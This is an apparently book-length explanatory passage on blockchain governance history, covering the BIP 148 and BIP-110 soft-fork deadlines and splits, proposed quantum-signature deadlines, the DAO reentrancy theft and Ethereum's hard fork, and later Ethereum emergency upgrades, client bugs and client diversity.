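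Miners nevertheless planned around the date. *User Activated Soft Fork Split Protection* (2017), a draft under discussion on the mailing list by 7 June, proposed that once 65% of 504 blocks supported it, miners would themselves reject blocks without a SegWit signal. This would keep BIP 148 nodes on the same chain as everyone else. BIP 91, which miners adopted in July, worked the same way. Even then, some BIP 148 supporters kept to their deadline. One of them, the company founder Ragnar Lifthrasir, told CoinDesk (2017) that a few miners had "a record of manipulation" and that their signals could not be trusted.

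From 23 July, BIP 91 required every block to signal support for SegWit. BIP 148 nodes therefore had no blocks to reject when their own rule took effect nine days later, and SegWit reached its 95% threshold on 8 August. Because the chain didn't split, nobody found out how many miners and exchanges would have stood by BIP 148 if it had.

Accounts of 2017 still disagree about whether the deadline or the New York Agreement ended the deadlock, because either one would have led miners to signal in July.

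The agreement explains why miners became willing to accept SegWit, and the deadline very probably explains why they hurried. Without BIP 148, they could have waited until the autumn and kept SegWit as leverage for the hard fork they wanted. The June draft was openly meant to prevent a split on 1 August, and miners finished with just over a week to spare. It is much less clear that the deadline would have worked without the agreement. Even if all the miners behind that 30% of blocks had enforced BIP 148, their chain would have had less than a one in five chance of overtaking the other after a split, unless more miners joined them.

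### BIP-110 and the two-block chain

In October 2025, Bitcoin Core effectively removed its default 83-byte limit on one kind of data output. The limit had only governed which transactions a node passed on, and supporters of the removal said that miners often included larger outputs anyway. Opponents responded with BIP-110, a plan to restrict data through the consensus rules. They wanted to stop people from storing images, text and other files in Bitcoin's blocks.

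In BIP-110, *Reduced Data Temporary Softfork*, Ohm (2025) argued that a miner collects the fee for arbitrary data once, while every node operator has to store it indefinitely without being paid. Under the proposal, for about a year, nodes would reject new data outputs above 83 bytes and most other pieces of data above 256 bytes. Coins created before the rules took effect would be exempt, so that nobody's existing money could be frozen.

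Peter Todd put the proposal's full text into a transaction that complied with its rules, showing how easy they would be to get round. Ohm accepted that people could still split a file into small pieces, but thought the extra cost and effort would make clear that such data was unwelcome. Other critics believed Bitcoin should carry any valid transaction whose sender pays the fee.

BIP-110 would activate early if 55% of the blocks in a period, or 1,109 of 2,016, signalled for it. Soft forks had usually required 95%, but Ohm considered the matter urgent and thought a temporary rule needed less support. The activation attempt could not expire. If miners never reached the threshold, then from block 961,632 onwards nodes would reject every block that did not signal, and the restrictions on data would follow two periods later, at block 965,664.

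The Block's *Bitcoin’s BIP-110 supporters split onto minority chain as main network pulls ahead* (2026) reported that 51 of the 2,016 blocks in the last period before the deadline, or 2.53%, signalled for BIP-110. All 51 came from Ocean, a mining pool whose chief technology officer, Luke Dashjr, had written the original draft of BIP-110. Two weeks earlier, orangesurf had predicted that the first block after the deadline would not signal and that BIP-110 nodes would then be stuck until a supporter found one that did. In the same discussion, Poinsot asked why a miner would waste a couple of hundred thousand dollars' worth of work on a dying chain.

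b10c (2026), in *BIP-110 monitoring stream*, recorded the split on 8 August. Miners found the last shared block at 19:33 UTC. Three minutes later the pool AntPool produced block 961,632 without a signal. At 20:12, to many people's surprise, a group called Roughnecks, mining through Ocean, found a rival block that did signal. They found a second at 21:49, by which time the main chain was five blocks ahead. Roughnecks stopped mining about six hours later. By 11 August the main chain led by more than 400 blocks, and the BIP-110 chain still had only two.

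### How long the fork would have taken

Until its first difficulty adjustment, a chain with a share *p* of the hash power finds a block every 10/*p* minutes on average, so a full 2,016-block adjustment period takes 14/*p* days. At *p* = 2.53%, a block takes 6.6 hours and the full period about 553 days.

Using the pace of the first few hours instead gives about 350 days until the first adjustment. CoinDesk's *Controversial Bitcoin fork BIP-110 mines two blocks, then stops* (2026) reported that the fork had produced two blocks in roughly eight hours, while the main chain produced 48. That is about 4% of the main chain's pace, and 14 days divided by 0.04 is 350 days. But miners find blocks at random, and two blocks are far too few to estimate hash power. The result is consistent with any share between about 0.5% and 15%, so the first adjustment could have taken anything from three months to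 more than seven years. The estimate based on 51 signals is much better, though it assumes that all those miners would have kept working on the fork. In February, Lopp had guessed that the fork would have about 1% of the hash power and find one or two blocks a day, so that the first adjustment would take nearly three years.

Bitcoin Cash had avoided this trap by changing its difficulty rules. If BIP-110's supporters had done the same, they would have lost their threat against other miners. Old nodes would have rejected the new blocks for having too little work, which would have made the soft fork a hard fork, and no other node would ever have switched to their chain.

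### Why BIP-110 lost

Dashjr said BIP-110 had the community's support and that "a tiny few bad actors" were attacking it. Ohm accused the large mining pools of colluding in a "secret hardfork" against the people who run nodes. The Defiant's *BIP-110 Bitcoin Fork Stalls at Two Blocks as Its Only Miner Quits* quotes both and reports that they wanted to replace Bitcoin's proof-of-work algorithm, which would make existing mining machines useless on their chain.

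The main chain kept its old rules, so the accusation of a hard fork is wrong. Nor did the pools need to collude. They earn fees from the data that BIP-110 would have banned, and so little hash power backed the proposal that each pool could safely ignore the deadline on its own. The price of bitcoin barely moved, so there was no sign of hidden support in the market either. Todd, a fierce critic of the proposal, thought it could have succeeded with wide support from exchanges and other businesses.

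BIP-110 did have users, and two days after the split, 3,125 of the 27,046 nodes that accept incoming connections, or about 12%, were stuck on its last block. That was more than four times the share of blocks that had signalled support for it, but it put no noticeable pressure on miners. Their owners could no longer see new payments on the main chain, and the campaign's website began publishing instructions for leaving.

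Some miners had also worked on the fork without knowing it, because Ocean's default connection sent their hash power to the BIP-110 chain for about 18 hours. The pool promised to repay them about 0.3 bitcoin in total.

On 9 August, in the mailing-list thread *BIP 110*, Atack (2026) proposed marking BIP-110 as closed. Greg Tonoski, a supporter of BIP-110, objected that it had been activated and that about 18,000 nodes were enforcing it. The procedure requires four weeks without objections, so the developer Anthony Towns suggested waiting to see whether the fork found another block in that time. Towns calculated that at less than one block every four weeks, the fork would need about 150 years to reach its next difficulty adjustment.

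### A deadline for old signatures

Bitcoin's developers may soon have to consider a deadline with far more money at stake. Even after a soft fork that added quantum-resistant signatures, someone with a powerful enough quantum computer could still steal coins whose owners had never moved them, including those attributed to Nakamoto. Some people therefore want nodes to reject the old signatures from a certain date.

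Opponents call this confiscation, because it would freeze the coins of anyone who missed the deadline. Michael Saylor, executive chairman of Strategy, a company that holds bitcoins, suggested phasing out vulnerable signatures and keeping unmoved coins out of circulation. Cory Klippsten, who runs Swan Bitcoin, called this "coin confiscation", and the companies Strive and Tether also rejected freezing Nakamoto's coins. Prior (2026), in *Nine Bitcoin Developers Target January 2027 Deadline For Quantum-Resistant Signatures*, reports that Saylor has since said they endorse no soft fork, hard fork or freeze.

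Charles Hoskinson, who founded the rival currency Cardano, answers that if the cryptography fails, no policy can stop someone with a powerful enough computer from taking Nakamoto's coins. He overstates this, because nodes that reject old signatures would also reject a thief's. But his point still weakens the property argument, because once forgery is possible, leaving the old signatures valid protects only owners who move their coins before a thief does. The network can only freeze the remaining coins or leave them for a thief to take and sell.

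Deciding when to act is harder. Saylor would accept a compulsory change only after independently verified proof that someone can forge the old signatures in practice. Waiting for proof avoids freezing anyone's money over a threat that may be decades away. But SegWit took twenty months from publication to activation, and after a similar change every owner would still have to move their coins. If the proof came first, thieves could steal coins throughout that time.

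A deadline for old signatures would also need miners to enforce it. A thief with forged signatures could offer miners a large share of the stolen coins as a fee for including the theft in a block. If most of the hash power accepted such offers, nodes that enforced the deadline would split off, as nodes that enforced BIP-110 without miners' support did. Exchanges would then matter more than they did in August, because they could refuse to trade coins from the chain that allowed the thefts.

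On 3 December 2026 nine developers, including Wuille and Corallo, announced that they would prioritize quantum-resistant signatures. They signed as individuals and said they knew of no concrete attack and had no confidential information. According to Cryptured's *Bitcoin developers set post-quantum signature draft target* (2026), they plan to publish drafts by the end of January 2027 for a signature scheme, a way for nodes to check it and at least one new type of output to hold the coins. They have set no activation date, and the planned drafts include no deadline for the old signatures.

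## The DAO hard fork

On 17 June 2016 an attacker took about 3.6 million ether, roughly 4.5% of the total supply, from an investment fund that ran on Ethereum. Every client had worked correctly, and every node agreed on what had happened. A month later most of the network switched to software that moved the money to a refund account.

### How the attacker emptied The DAO

The DAO, short for decentralised autonomous organisation, was a fund in the form of an Ethereum contract that the company Slock.it had written. Investors sent it ether in exchange for tokens, which let them vote on which projects to finance. Shin's *'Will ETH Survive?'* puts the total invested at $139 million, just under 15% of all ether.

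Investors who wanted to leave had to split off their share into a new contract, called a child DAO. The split function sent their ether to the child DAO, then paid any reward they had earned, and only then set their balance to zero. *Ten years after Ethereum’s DAO disaster, it’s time to try again* (Sirer, 2026) compares this order to a cash machine that hands over the money before deducting it from the account.

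The order mattered because of how Ethereum makes payments. If the recipient is another contract, the payment can run that contract's code before the payer's own function has finished. The attacker collected the reward with a contract whose code called the split function again. Suppose the attacker's tokens were worth 100 ether:

| Step | Attacker's recorded balance | Ether in the child DAO |
|---|---|---|
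| The attacker calls the split function, which sends 100 ether | 100 | 100 |
| The reward payment runs the attacker's code, which calls the function again | 100 | 200 |
| The second reward payment does the same | 100 | 300 |
| The attacker's code stops, and the function finally clears the balance | 0 | 300 |

Programmers call this flaw reentrancy. Ethereum limited how deeply calls could be nested, so the attacker could repeat the withdrawal only about 30 times in one transaction. But just before the function cleared the balance, the attacker's code moved the tokens to a second account, so the attacker could use them again in the next transaction.

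This type of flaw was already known. Sirer, then a computer scientist at Cornell University, recalls that a colleague had warned about reentrant contracts in August 2014. In May 2016 Sirer and two others called for a moratorium on The DAO because of both its voting rules and its code. In the week before the theft, developers discussed a similar attack on other contracts, and CoinDesk's *Leaderless DAO Put to the Test Following Ethereum Vulnerability* (2016) stated on 14 June that The DAO's version of the problem had been found and reportedly fixed. According to WithSecure Labs (2016), Stephan Tual of Slock.it had written two days earlier that The DAO was not at risk.

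Slock.it's fix changed only the function that paid rewards, making it record each payment before sending it so that a second call would pay zero. But even a payment of zero ran the recipient's code, which could still call the split function before that function had cleared the balance. Each function looked safe to a reviewer who read it alone. Slock.it also couldn't install the fix itself, because nobody can edit a contract once it is on the chain. The token holders would have had to vote to move the money to a new contract.

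### A theft within the rules

On the day of the theft, Ethereum's co-founder wrote in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* (Buterin, 2016) that the problem affected only The DAO and that "Ethereum itself is perfectly safe". This was correct. Unlike Bitcoin's client in the 2010 overflow incident, which had accepted coins that its own rules were meant to forbid, Ethereum's nodes had run The DAO's code exactly as Slock.it had written it. Someone claiming to be the attacker made the same point in an open letter quoted in Fortune (2016). The writer described studying the code, finding that it rewarded splitting with additional ether, and having "rightfully claimed 3,641,694 ether".

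Within hours, developers and exchange operators were arguing in a private Skype group about a reversal. In Shin's account, an Ethereum insider named Dino Mark told the exchanges that Bitcoin had rolled back its chain in 2013. The comparison was poor because Bitcoin's nodes had disagreed in 2013 about which blocks were valid, so one side had to abandon its history. Ethereum had only one history in 2016, and the proposal was to change its outcome.

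The attacker could not spend the ether yet because it was in a child DAO, which had inherited The DAO's code, including a period of about 27 days in which new members could join. After that, the attacker still had to go through another withdrawal procedure. CoinDesk later gave 27 July as the earliest date the attacker could have withdrawn the ether. These rules, which had also made it hard for honest investors to leave The DAO, gave everyone else almost six weeks to respond.

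During that time, a group of "white hats", people who use attackers' methods to protect others, copied the attack. They drained most of the remaining ether into their own child DAO before anyone else could steal it. But they now held other people's money in a contract with the same flaw, and the original attacker could follow them into it.

### The soft fork in Geth 1.4.8

Buterin's first proposal was a soft fork to freeze the money. From a chosen block onwards, miners would treat any transaction as invalid if it reduced the balance of The DAO or one of its child DAOs. This would have stopped the attacker from withdrawing while people discussed a refund.

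On 24 June the Geth team released version 1.4.8, nicknamed "DAO Wars", which let miners decide whether to impose the freeze. *DAO Wars* (Szilágyi, 2016) explained how they could vote through the gas limit. Gas measures computation on Ethereum, and each block has a limit on the total it can use. Miners can raise or lower that limit slightly with each block. Those who wanted the freeze would start Geth with an option that pushed the limit down from 4.7 million. If it was at or below 4 million at block 1,800,000, about six days after the release, all updated miners would enforce the freeze, including those who had voted against it.

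A miner could change the limit by about 0.1% per block. If 60% of the hash power pushed it down and 40% pushed it up, it would fall from 4.7 to 4 million in about 830 blocks, or three to four hours. The result depended on what the majority wanted in the final hours, and a miner who did nothing in effect voted against. Owners of other nodes had no vote, and Szilágyi told them the update mattered little to them because their nodes would accept either outcome.

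The freeze would also have blocked every child DAO, including those of investors who had left honestly, until a later release exempted them. Some people expected the attacker to offer miners a share of the ether for letting the withdrawal through. Buterin thought miners would refuse, mainly because other miners would reject the blocks of a pool that accepted the offer alone.

### Why the freeze could not work

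The soft fork was due to take effect on 30 June, and by 28 June miners were voting heavily for it. That day Sirer and two Cornell students, Tjaden Hess and River Keefer, published a post on the research blog Hacking Distributed describing a way to attack the fork (2016).

Ethereum normally protects miners from pointless work by charging the sender for gas even if a transaction fails halfway. Under the soft fork, however, a transaction that touched the frozen contracts would be invalid, so a miner could not include it in a block or collect a fee. An attacker could write a transaction that performed a long computation and called a frozen contract only in its last step. The miner would do all the work before discovering the forbidden call and having to throw the transaction away. The attacker could send thousands of these at almost no cost, and offer a very high fee on each so that miners would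 try them first, which would have left blocks nearly empty.

Miners could not reliably recognise such transactions without running them. The attacker could disguise the contract's address, or write code that made the forbidden call only after a certain block number, and no method can predict what every possible program will do. Asking ordinary nodes to run each transaction before passing it on would only have moved the work to people who earned nothing from it. The obvious remedy, recording the transaction as failed and charging the attacker for it, required a hard fork because existing nodes would have calculated that the call succeeded and rejected any block that recorded it differently.

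Hacking Distributed's *Ethereum is Inherently Secure Against Censorship* concluded from this that whenever a majority of miners tries to exclude transactions based on what the transactions do when executed, anyone can punish those miners in the same way. The title overstates the result, since miners can still exclude transactions by features that take little computation to check, such as the sender's address. But the post's objection was decisive against a freeze aimed at a contract, because anyone can reach a contract through other contracts.

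Miners reversed their votes within hours, and the developers withdrew the release. Ether fell by about 10%. Some people with ties to Slock.it complained that the researchers should have reported the flaw privately. The researchers answered that nobody could exploit it before the soft fork took effect, that they had told Ethereum's lead developers in advance, and that the miners who were voting needed to know. They were right. Secrecy protects people who are already running vulnerable software, but here the public warning stopped the vulnerable rule before it took effect.

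### The plan for a hard fork

That left a choice between doing nothing and a hard fork. Hacking Distributed estimated that if people did nothing, The DAO's investors would lose between 30% and 100% of their money. A petition, *Hard fork Ethereum to revert the hack of The DAO*, had already asked for a hard fork in June and stated that Buterin supported the idea.

*To fork or not to fork* (Wilcke, 2016) set out the specification on 15 July. Developers would list The DAO, its child DAOs and the accounts that held investors' overpayments. At the start of block 1,920,000, upgraded nodes would move all the ether in those accounts to a new contract, whose main function was to return 1 ether for every 100 DAO tokens sent to it.

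The fork did not undo any blocks, though people often call it a rollback. Every other payment made since the theft stood. *EIP-779*, the official record of the fork (Detrio, 2017), calls it an "irregular state change" and notes that it altered no protocol rules. It was still a hard fork because each Ethereum block contains a hash that depends on all account balances. Once the fork had moved the stolen funds, old nodes would calculate a different hash and reject the new blocks.

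Wilcke, who led the Geth team, wrote that no single body could make the decision, including the Ethereum Foundation, which funded much of the development. The team would choose Geth's default setting by a vote on the website Carbonvote, tallied at block 1,894,000, about a day after the announcement and four days before the fork. Wilcke blamed the short notice on the attacker's deadline.

### Did Ethereum's users consent?

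Holders voted on Carbonvote by sending a transaction of zero ether to one of two addresses, one for the fork and one against. The site weighted each vote by the sending account's balance, so an account with 100 ether counted as much as 100 accounts with one ether each. In the comments on AVC's *Hard Forks* (2016), the writer William Mougayar called the method imperfect but said it had worked, and wished for a two-thirds majority. Votes for the fork made up more than 85% of the ether counted, which would have met that threshold.

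Low turnout was the larger problem. *Blockchain Governance Considerations* (Buterin, 2017) puts it at 4.5% of all ether and adds that a few large holders dominated the vote. Holders of less than 4% of the supply voted to recover a fund that had held nearly 15% of it. Investors in The DAO had an obvious reason to vote, and they could have produced the whole result themselves with a modest amount of ether held outside the fund. The vote therefore cannot show whether people with nothing to recover wanted the fork.

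Carbonvote excluded known exchange addresses, because an exchange could otherwise have voted with its customers' deposits, but it could not detect bribery. Hacking Distributed's *On-Chain Vote Buying and the Rise of Dark DAOs* (2018) argues that any voting system in which people create their own keys is open to vote buying and coercion. There is no sign that anyone bought votes in 2016, but many people on both sides had enough money at stake to consider it.

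Geth's default setting extended the effect of this small vote to many more people. In version 1.4.8, an operator had to select an option to support the soft fork. Three weeks later, after the Carbonvote result, an operator who upgraded to version 1.4.10 joined the hard fork unless they selected an option to oppose it. Both releases let operators choose, but those who upgraded without selecting an option counted against intervention in June and for it in July. Operators who did not upgrade stayed on the old chain, whatever they thought of the theft.

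It is hard to tell from the miners' behaviour whether they favoured the hard fork. They had voted explicitly on the soft fork, with a stated threshold, and changed their votes when they learned of a technical danger. On the hard fork they voted mainly by choosing which chain to mine. A miner who disliked the fork but expected exchanges, developers and other miners to follow it had good reason to go along, because the old chain's coins might have been worthless. Buterin later described votes like Carbonvote as flags that help people act together. Carbonvote's result came four days before miners had to choose a chain in July 2016, and most of them followed it.

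The best evidence of consent to the fork came afterward, when everyone who had held ether had coins on both chains and could sell whichever they trusted less. Most of the value stayed with the chain that had returned the money, but that chain also had the advantage of keeping the name Ethereum and most of the developers.

### Block 1,920,000 and the chain that stayed behind

The fork took effect on 20 July, a week before the attacker could have moved the ether. *Hard Fork Completed* (Buterin, 2016) reported that the fork had moved about 12 million ether and that roughly 85% of miners were working on the new chain. Most of the 12 million came from the white hats, who wanted to return it anyway. Investors had withdrawn about 4.5 million by the time of the post.

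Some miners and users who rejected the fork kept the old chain going and named it Ethereum Classic. A small chain could survive more easily on Ethereum than on Bitcoin because Ethereum adjusted its difficulty with every block. Under the formula then in use, a chain left with 1% of the hash power would have returned to at least half its normal speed in about a day. Within a few days of the fork, the exchange Poloniex began trading the old chain's coin, so miners on that chain could sell what they earned.

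By September, Ethereum Classic was the sixth-largest cryptocurrency, with coins worth $119 million, according to Fortune (2016). That was little more than a tenth of Ethereum's value. The thief still held about 5% of Ethereum Classic's coins, some $7 million, because nobody had moved the stolen ether on that chain. Ethereum Classic still exists, but Sirer puts its value in 2026 at far below 1% of Ethereum's.

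Because both chains survived, users also faced replay attacks. Suppose Alice has 10 coins on each chain and sends Bob her 10 ether on Ethereum. Her signed transaction is public, and it does not identify which chain it is for because the fork left the transaction format unchanged. Bob, or anyone else, can copy it to Ethereum Classic. The signature is valid there too, so Bob also receives Alice's 10 classic coins.

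Exchanges were especially exposed because a customer could withdraw ether and then replay the withdrawal to collect the exchange's classic coins too. Owners had to separate their coins first to protect themselves, for example by sending them through a contract that checked which chain it was on and forwarded them to a different address on each. Buterin warned about replay in his post but told users with no interest in the old chain that they need not worry, which was true only while the old coins were worthless. The fork's developers had prepared for a change that nearly everyone would accept, and had not built in the replay protection that Bitcoin Cash included a year later for a split that was meant to last.

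### The case for and against reversing the theft

Supporters mostly argued that the fork would prevent harm. Mark told the exchanges that if the thief sold millions of ether, the price would collapse to 50 cents. In IBTimes UK's *Ethereum's Vitalik Buterin*, Sirer said that doing nothing could bring bad publicity and months of moves and countermoves between attackers and rescuers. He thought that undoing a mistake so early in a system's life would set no precedent. Buterin agreed that it was less of a precedent than people feared, because developers had learned to be careful and would avoid concentrating large risks in single contracts. He also considered hard forks more democratic than soft forks, since the whole community has to take part and a few miners cannot impose one.

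Exchange operators made the strongest objections in the first hours. Philip Potter of Bitfinex said the problem was with The DAO, not ether. He also predicted that once governments saw a "leaderless" network reverse a transaction under pressure, they would apply pressure too. Tristan D'Agosta of Poloniex expected an unreliable blockchain to frighten the market more than a theft would. Garzik, one of the developers who had repaired Bitcoin in 2010, called the blacklisting of specific accounts a "very bad precedent" in a post reproduced by CriptoNoticias (2016).

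Other critics objected to who would benefit. Fortune reported that some influential supporters of the fork had invested in The DAO themselves. The exchange BitMEX asked on its blog how Buterin and the community would choose which future victims to save, and said that Buterin was setting himself up as "Ether Jesus" by endorsing the rescue.

Alex Van de Sande, a designer at the Ethereum Foundation, had worked on the soft fork and the white-hat rescue, hoping to avoid a hard fork. He told IBTimes UK that he had once believed such a reversal should not be technically possible, but that merely debating it had shown it would always be possible. He did not want a world in which "a very wealthy minority, or a very angry majority" could take people's property.

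His point undermines the simplest version of the argument that code is law. If the attacker was entitled to whatever The DAO's code allowed, users were equally entitled to run a client that recorded different balances. If users had refused to fork in 2016, they would still have had that power, but people would have been less likely to expect them to use it. That matters to anyone deciding whether to keep money on a blockchain.

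Given the facts in June 2016, the case for the fork was good. The thief held a large share of a young currency, the stolen ether was still in one place, and the refund took nothing from anyone except the thief. The weak part was the claim that the community had simply decided. The developers chose the options, the voting tool, the date of the tally and what the result would control, although Sirer argued that they had only reacted to clear public feeling.

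### Later requests for a reversal

If critics were right that the fork set a precedent, other victims should have been able to get the same treatment. Two later requests were large enough to test this fairly.

The first involved Parity, a company co-founded by Gavin Wood, one of Ethereum's original developers. Parity made an Ethereum client and a contract for shared wallets. In November 2017 a user took control of code that hundreds of these wallets depended on and deleted it, which froze about 514,000 ether in 587 wallets. Nobody had stolen the ether or had a competing claim to it, so a rescue would have had no direct victim. In April 2018 Afri Schoedon, who worked for Parity, proposed in EIP-999 a hard fork to restore the deleted code. In a vote weighted by ether, about 55% was against and 39% in favour. Ethereum's developers never adopted the proposal.

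Parity's owners were well connected. Wood had described a procedure for the DAO refund in 2016, and more than half of the frozen ether belonged to a project that he led. The refusal therefore counts against the suspicion that such people could always get a fork. But there was less pressure to act than after the DAO theft. The frozen ether was about 0.5% of the supply, no thief was waiting to sell it, and a rescue had no deadline. Opponents could also point to Ethereum Classic as proof that a disputed fork can split the currency.

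The second request followed the theft of about 400,000 ether, along with related tokens, from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. The total was worth roughly $1.5 billion, and American investigators blamed North Korea. Arthur Hayes, a co-founder of BitMEX, publicly asked Buterin whether he would support rolling back the chain. Hayes cited the 2016 fork as a precedent, as its critics had predicted people would. Ethereum had already voted against immutability, he said, so it might as well do so again.

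The proposal to reverse the Bybit theft failed, and there were strong practical reasons against it. Tim Beiko, who coordinated Ethereum's core developers, pointed out that The DAO's ether had been stuck in known contracts for a month. Bybit's thieves started moving and exchanging the stolen ether at once. A transfer like the one in 2016 would soon have meant taking ether from people who had bought it without knowing where it came from. A true rollback would have cancelled every payment since the theft, but people would have kept the dollars and other currencies they had received in return.

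These refusals suggest that the DAO fork did not make reversals routine, though they don't rule out another exception. The Bybit case shows mainly that a reversal is practical only if the stolen money stays put. The Parity case is stronger evidence, because a repair was feasible and opponents still prevailed. Victims have since looked elsewhere for help. After a large theft from the Ethereum project Kelp in April 2026, other projects and companies put more than $300 million into a relief fund, according to Travers Smith's *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* (2026). Potter's fear that governments would demand reversals is harder to judge, since private parties made the requests in both the Bybit and Parity cases.

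### The unclaimed money

Many late buyers never collected their full refund. The price of 100 DAO tokens had risen from 1 ether to 1.5 during the sale, but the refund contract paid only 1, and buyers had to claim the difference separately. Unchained's *TheDAO to Become New $220 Million Ethereum Security Fund* (2026) reports that about 70,500 ether of these overpayments was still unclaimed in January 2026. The DAO's curators, the trustees who dealt with unusual claims, controlled an account holding another 4,600 ether's worth, mostly tokens that people had sent to the wrong address.

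In 2016 the organisers promised that anything left unclaimed by 31 January 2017 would support contract security. DL News' *TheDAO returns with $220m to fund Ethereum security* reports that almost everyone forgot this promise until a researcher known as Fade found the old blog post. In January 2026 a group including Buterin and Griff Green, a former Slock.it employee, announced a fund to fulfil it. The fund would stake 69,420 ether and spend the income, then estimated at almost $8 million a year. The original owners could still claim the staked ether itself.

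The first grants came from a pool of 500 ether, worth about $1.09 million, in a round that ran from 21 April to 1 May. The fund used quadratic funding, which adds more to projects with many small donors than to projects with a few large ones. EtherWorld's *TheDAO Security Fund Deploys Its First $1M* (2026) describes the rules.

A second round opened in September, and one of the most obvious candidates, the Security Alliance (SEAL), did badly in it. SEAL runs a round-the-clock hotline for thefts in progress, and grew out of improvised groups like the one that met on Skype in 2016. It also lets projects authorise white hats in advance to rescue their money during an attack. SEAL's three applications asked for $370,000. By late November they had attracted $206 in donations (Harrison, 2026, *Security Alliance’s latest funding bids lag by 88% despite on-chain crime wave*). After a contributor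 complained publicly, the total rose to about $47,000, but each application was still short of the 25% it needed to qualify for money from the fund. The value of the fund's holdings had meanwhile fallen with the price of ether, from $220 million to about $116 million.

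## Ethereum's emergency upgrades and multiple clients

Two months after the DAO fork, Ethereum's developers began preparing another hard fork, and this time hardly anyone objected. An attacker was slowing down the whole network, and the fix didn't take money from anyone.

### The attacks of autumn 2016

The gas prices of Ethereum's operations are consensus rules, because nodes must agree on when a transaction has run out of gas. If an operation's price is far too low for the work it requires, an attacker can keep every node busy for little money.

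The attacker first exploited a flaw that only Geth had. Developers published a warning on 18 September 2016, and Softpedia reported that they fixed Geth the next day. Meanwhile, they told miners to switch to Parity, the other main client, according to crypto.news' *Overview of Recent Ethereum Attacks; Impact on the Network*.

On 22 September the attacker moved on to a flaw in Ethereum's rules, which both clients followed. The EXTCODESIZE operation, which looks up the size of another contract's code, cost only 20 gas even though a node might have to read the answer from disk. *The Ethereum network is currently undergoing a DoS attack* (Wilcke, 2016) warned miners that the attacker was using it about 50,000 times per block. This took only 1 million gas, well within a block's limit. *Transaction spam attack* (Buterin, 2016) reported that some blocks took 20 to 60 seconds to check and that miners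 were producing blocks at a half to a third of the usual rate. The clients still agreed on which blocks were valid.

Miners could weaken the attack immediately by lowering the gas limit, but that also left less room for ordinary payments. A lasting fix required higher gas costs, which required a hard fork. Swende (2016) told operators about the fork on 13 October in *Announcement of imminent hard fork for EIP150 gas cost changes*. It took effect five days later, 26 days after the attacker first exploited EXTCODESIZE. The fork raised the cost of that operation to 700 gas, so 50,000 uses would have needed 35 million gas, several times the block limit.

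The attacker had used another underpriced operation to create millions of empty accounts, which every node had to store. A second hard fork, on 22 November, made nodes delete an empty account whenever a transaction touched it. It also added the replay protection that the DAO fork had lacked.

Even people who had rejected the DAO fork accepted higher gas prices. Ethereum Classic's *Why Another Hard Fork To Deal With The Recent Denial Of Service* (2016) argued that the increase should not be controversial, and Ethereum Classic raised its own prices a week after Ethereum. Some of its operators would have had little choice. Burns (2016) pointed out in *ECIP 1015* that nodes running Ethereum's clients with an option that opposed the DAO fork would switch to the new prices automatically.

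The new prices soon became too low, because lookups get slower as the number of accounts grows. ChainSecurity (2021), a firm that audits contracts, reported that by 2021 an attacker could again have built blocks that took ordinary computers more than 70 seconds to check. Nobody was exploiting the flaw this time, so developers kept it secret, raised the prices in a scheduled upgrade in April and let ChainSecurity publish the details in May.

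### Geth and Parity disagree

On 24 November 2016, two days after the second fork, a transaction touched some empty accounts and then ran out of gas. Nodes must undo everything such a transaction did. Parity restored the accounts, but Geth left them deleted, so the two clients began to follow different chains.

The proposal behind the fork had not specified what to do in this case. Geth's developers released a correction within a day. Parity turned out to have a smaller mistake of the same kind, and the developers made Geth match Parity's behaviour, including the mistake. This was quicker than correcting both clients, and the empty accounts would soon be gone anyway.

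### Stopping Constantinople a day early

In Ethereum's next emergency, developers had to stop an upgrade. Jameson had told operators in *Ethereum Constantinople Upgrade Announcement* (2019) to prepare for a hard fork at block 7,080,000, expected on 16 January 2019. On 15 January, ChainSecurity reported in *Constantinople enables new Reentrancy Attack* (2019) that the new rules would make some existing contracts unsafe.

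After the DAO theft, many programmers protected their contracts with a payment function that passes only 2,300 gas to the recipient. Changing a stored value required at least 5,000 gas, so the recipient's code could not do much harm. The Constantinople upgrade would have reduced the requirement to 200 gas for a value that the same transaction had already changed.

ChainSecurity's example was a contract that divides a deposit between two people by a stored percentage. An attacker who controls both accounts first sets the percentage to 100, which lowers the gas fee for later changes, and then requests the money. The contract sends the whole deposit to the first account, whose code resets the percentage to zero. The contract then uses the new percentage to calculate the second payment, so it sends the whole deposit again, to the second account, using other customers' money.

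ChainSecurity had reported the problem privately through the Ethereum Foundation's bug bounty programme. Client developers and other projects discussed it on a call and, about nine hours after the report, decided to postpone the fork. Researchers had searched the blockchain and found no vulnerable contract, but they did not have enough time to be sure. Infura lists seven authors for the joint notice, including the Parity team, the Ethereum Foundation and the wallet company MyCrypto. Each could publish it to its own followers, as MyCrypto did in *Ethereum Constantinople Postponed Out of an Abundance of Caution* (2019).

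Postponing the fork still required new software, because the activation block was written into clients that operators had already installed. Emergency versions of Geth and Parity removed it, and operators could instead go back to an older version. Only operators who had already prepared for the upgrade were at risk and needed to act. On a call three days later, developers agreed on a new date in late February (The Next Web, 2019), and Constantinople took effect on 28 February without the dangerous change.

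A delay was easy to agree on because it left everything as it was and had few downsides. Developers may soon need another one. New gas prices in Glamsterdam, Ethereum's next upgrade, could break thousands of existing contracts. Smith (2026), in *Ethereum's Glamsterdam Upgrade May Slip Into 2027*, reports that developers are investigating this before they activate the upgrade.

### How large can a faulty client be?

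Ethereum's developers wanted several clients from the start. During the 2016 attacks, Jameson of the Ethereum Foundation argued in CoinDesk's *So, Ethereum's Blockchain is Still Under Attack…* that a variety of clients makes it harder for an attack to affect every node. Developers can also find mistakes by comparing clients. In February 2025, someone reported that Geth and Nethermind gave different results for a cryptographic function due in the next upgrade. According to *BLS12-381 Pairing Consensus Issue* (2025), Nethermind passed all three of the reporter's test cases while Geth passed only one, which confirmed the problem 75 minutes after the report.

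Since 2022 each node has needed two programs. An execution client, such as Geth, Nethermind, Besu, Erigon or Reth, runs the transactions. A consensus client, such as Prysm, Lighthouse, Teku or Lodestar, handles the validators' votes.

Validators vote once per epoch, which lasts 6.4 minutes (32 slots of 12 seconds). Each vote links an earlier checkpoint to a newer one. If validators with at least two thirds of the stake vote for the same link, the newer checkpoint becomes justified. If they then justify the next checkpoint too, the first of the two becomes final, and nodes will not abandon it unless their operators intervene.

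Suppose validators with a share *f* of the stake use a client that accepts an invalid block. They vote for the chain containing it, and the remaining 1 − *f* vote for the valid chain.

| Faulty client's share | Stake voting for the valid chain | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *f* ≤ 1/3 | At least 2/3 | The valid chain continues to finalize |
| 1/3 < *f* < 2/3 | Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Neither chain can finalize |
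| *f* ≥ 2/3 | At most 1/3 | The invalid chain finalizes |

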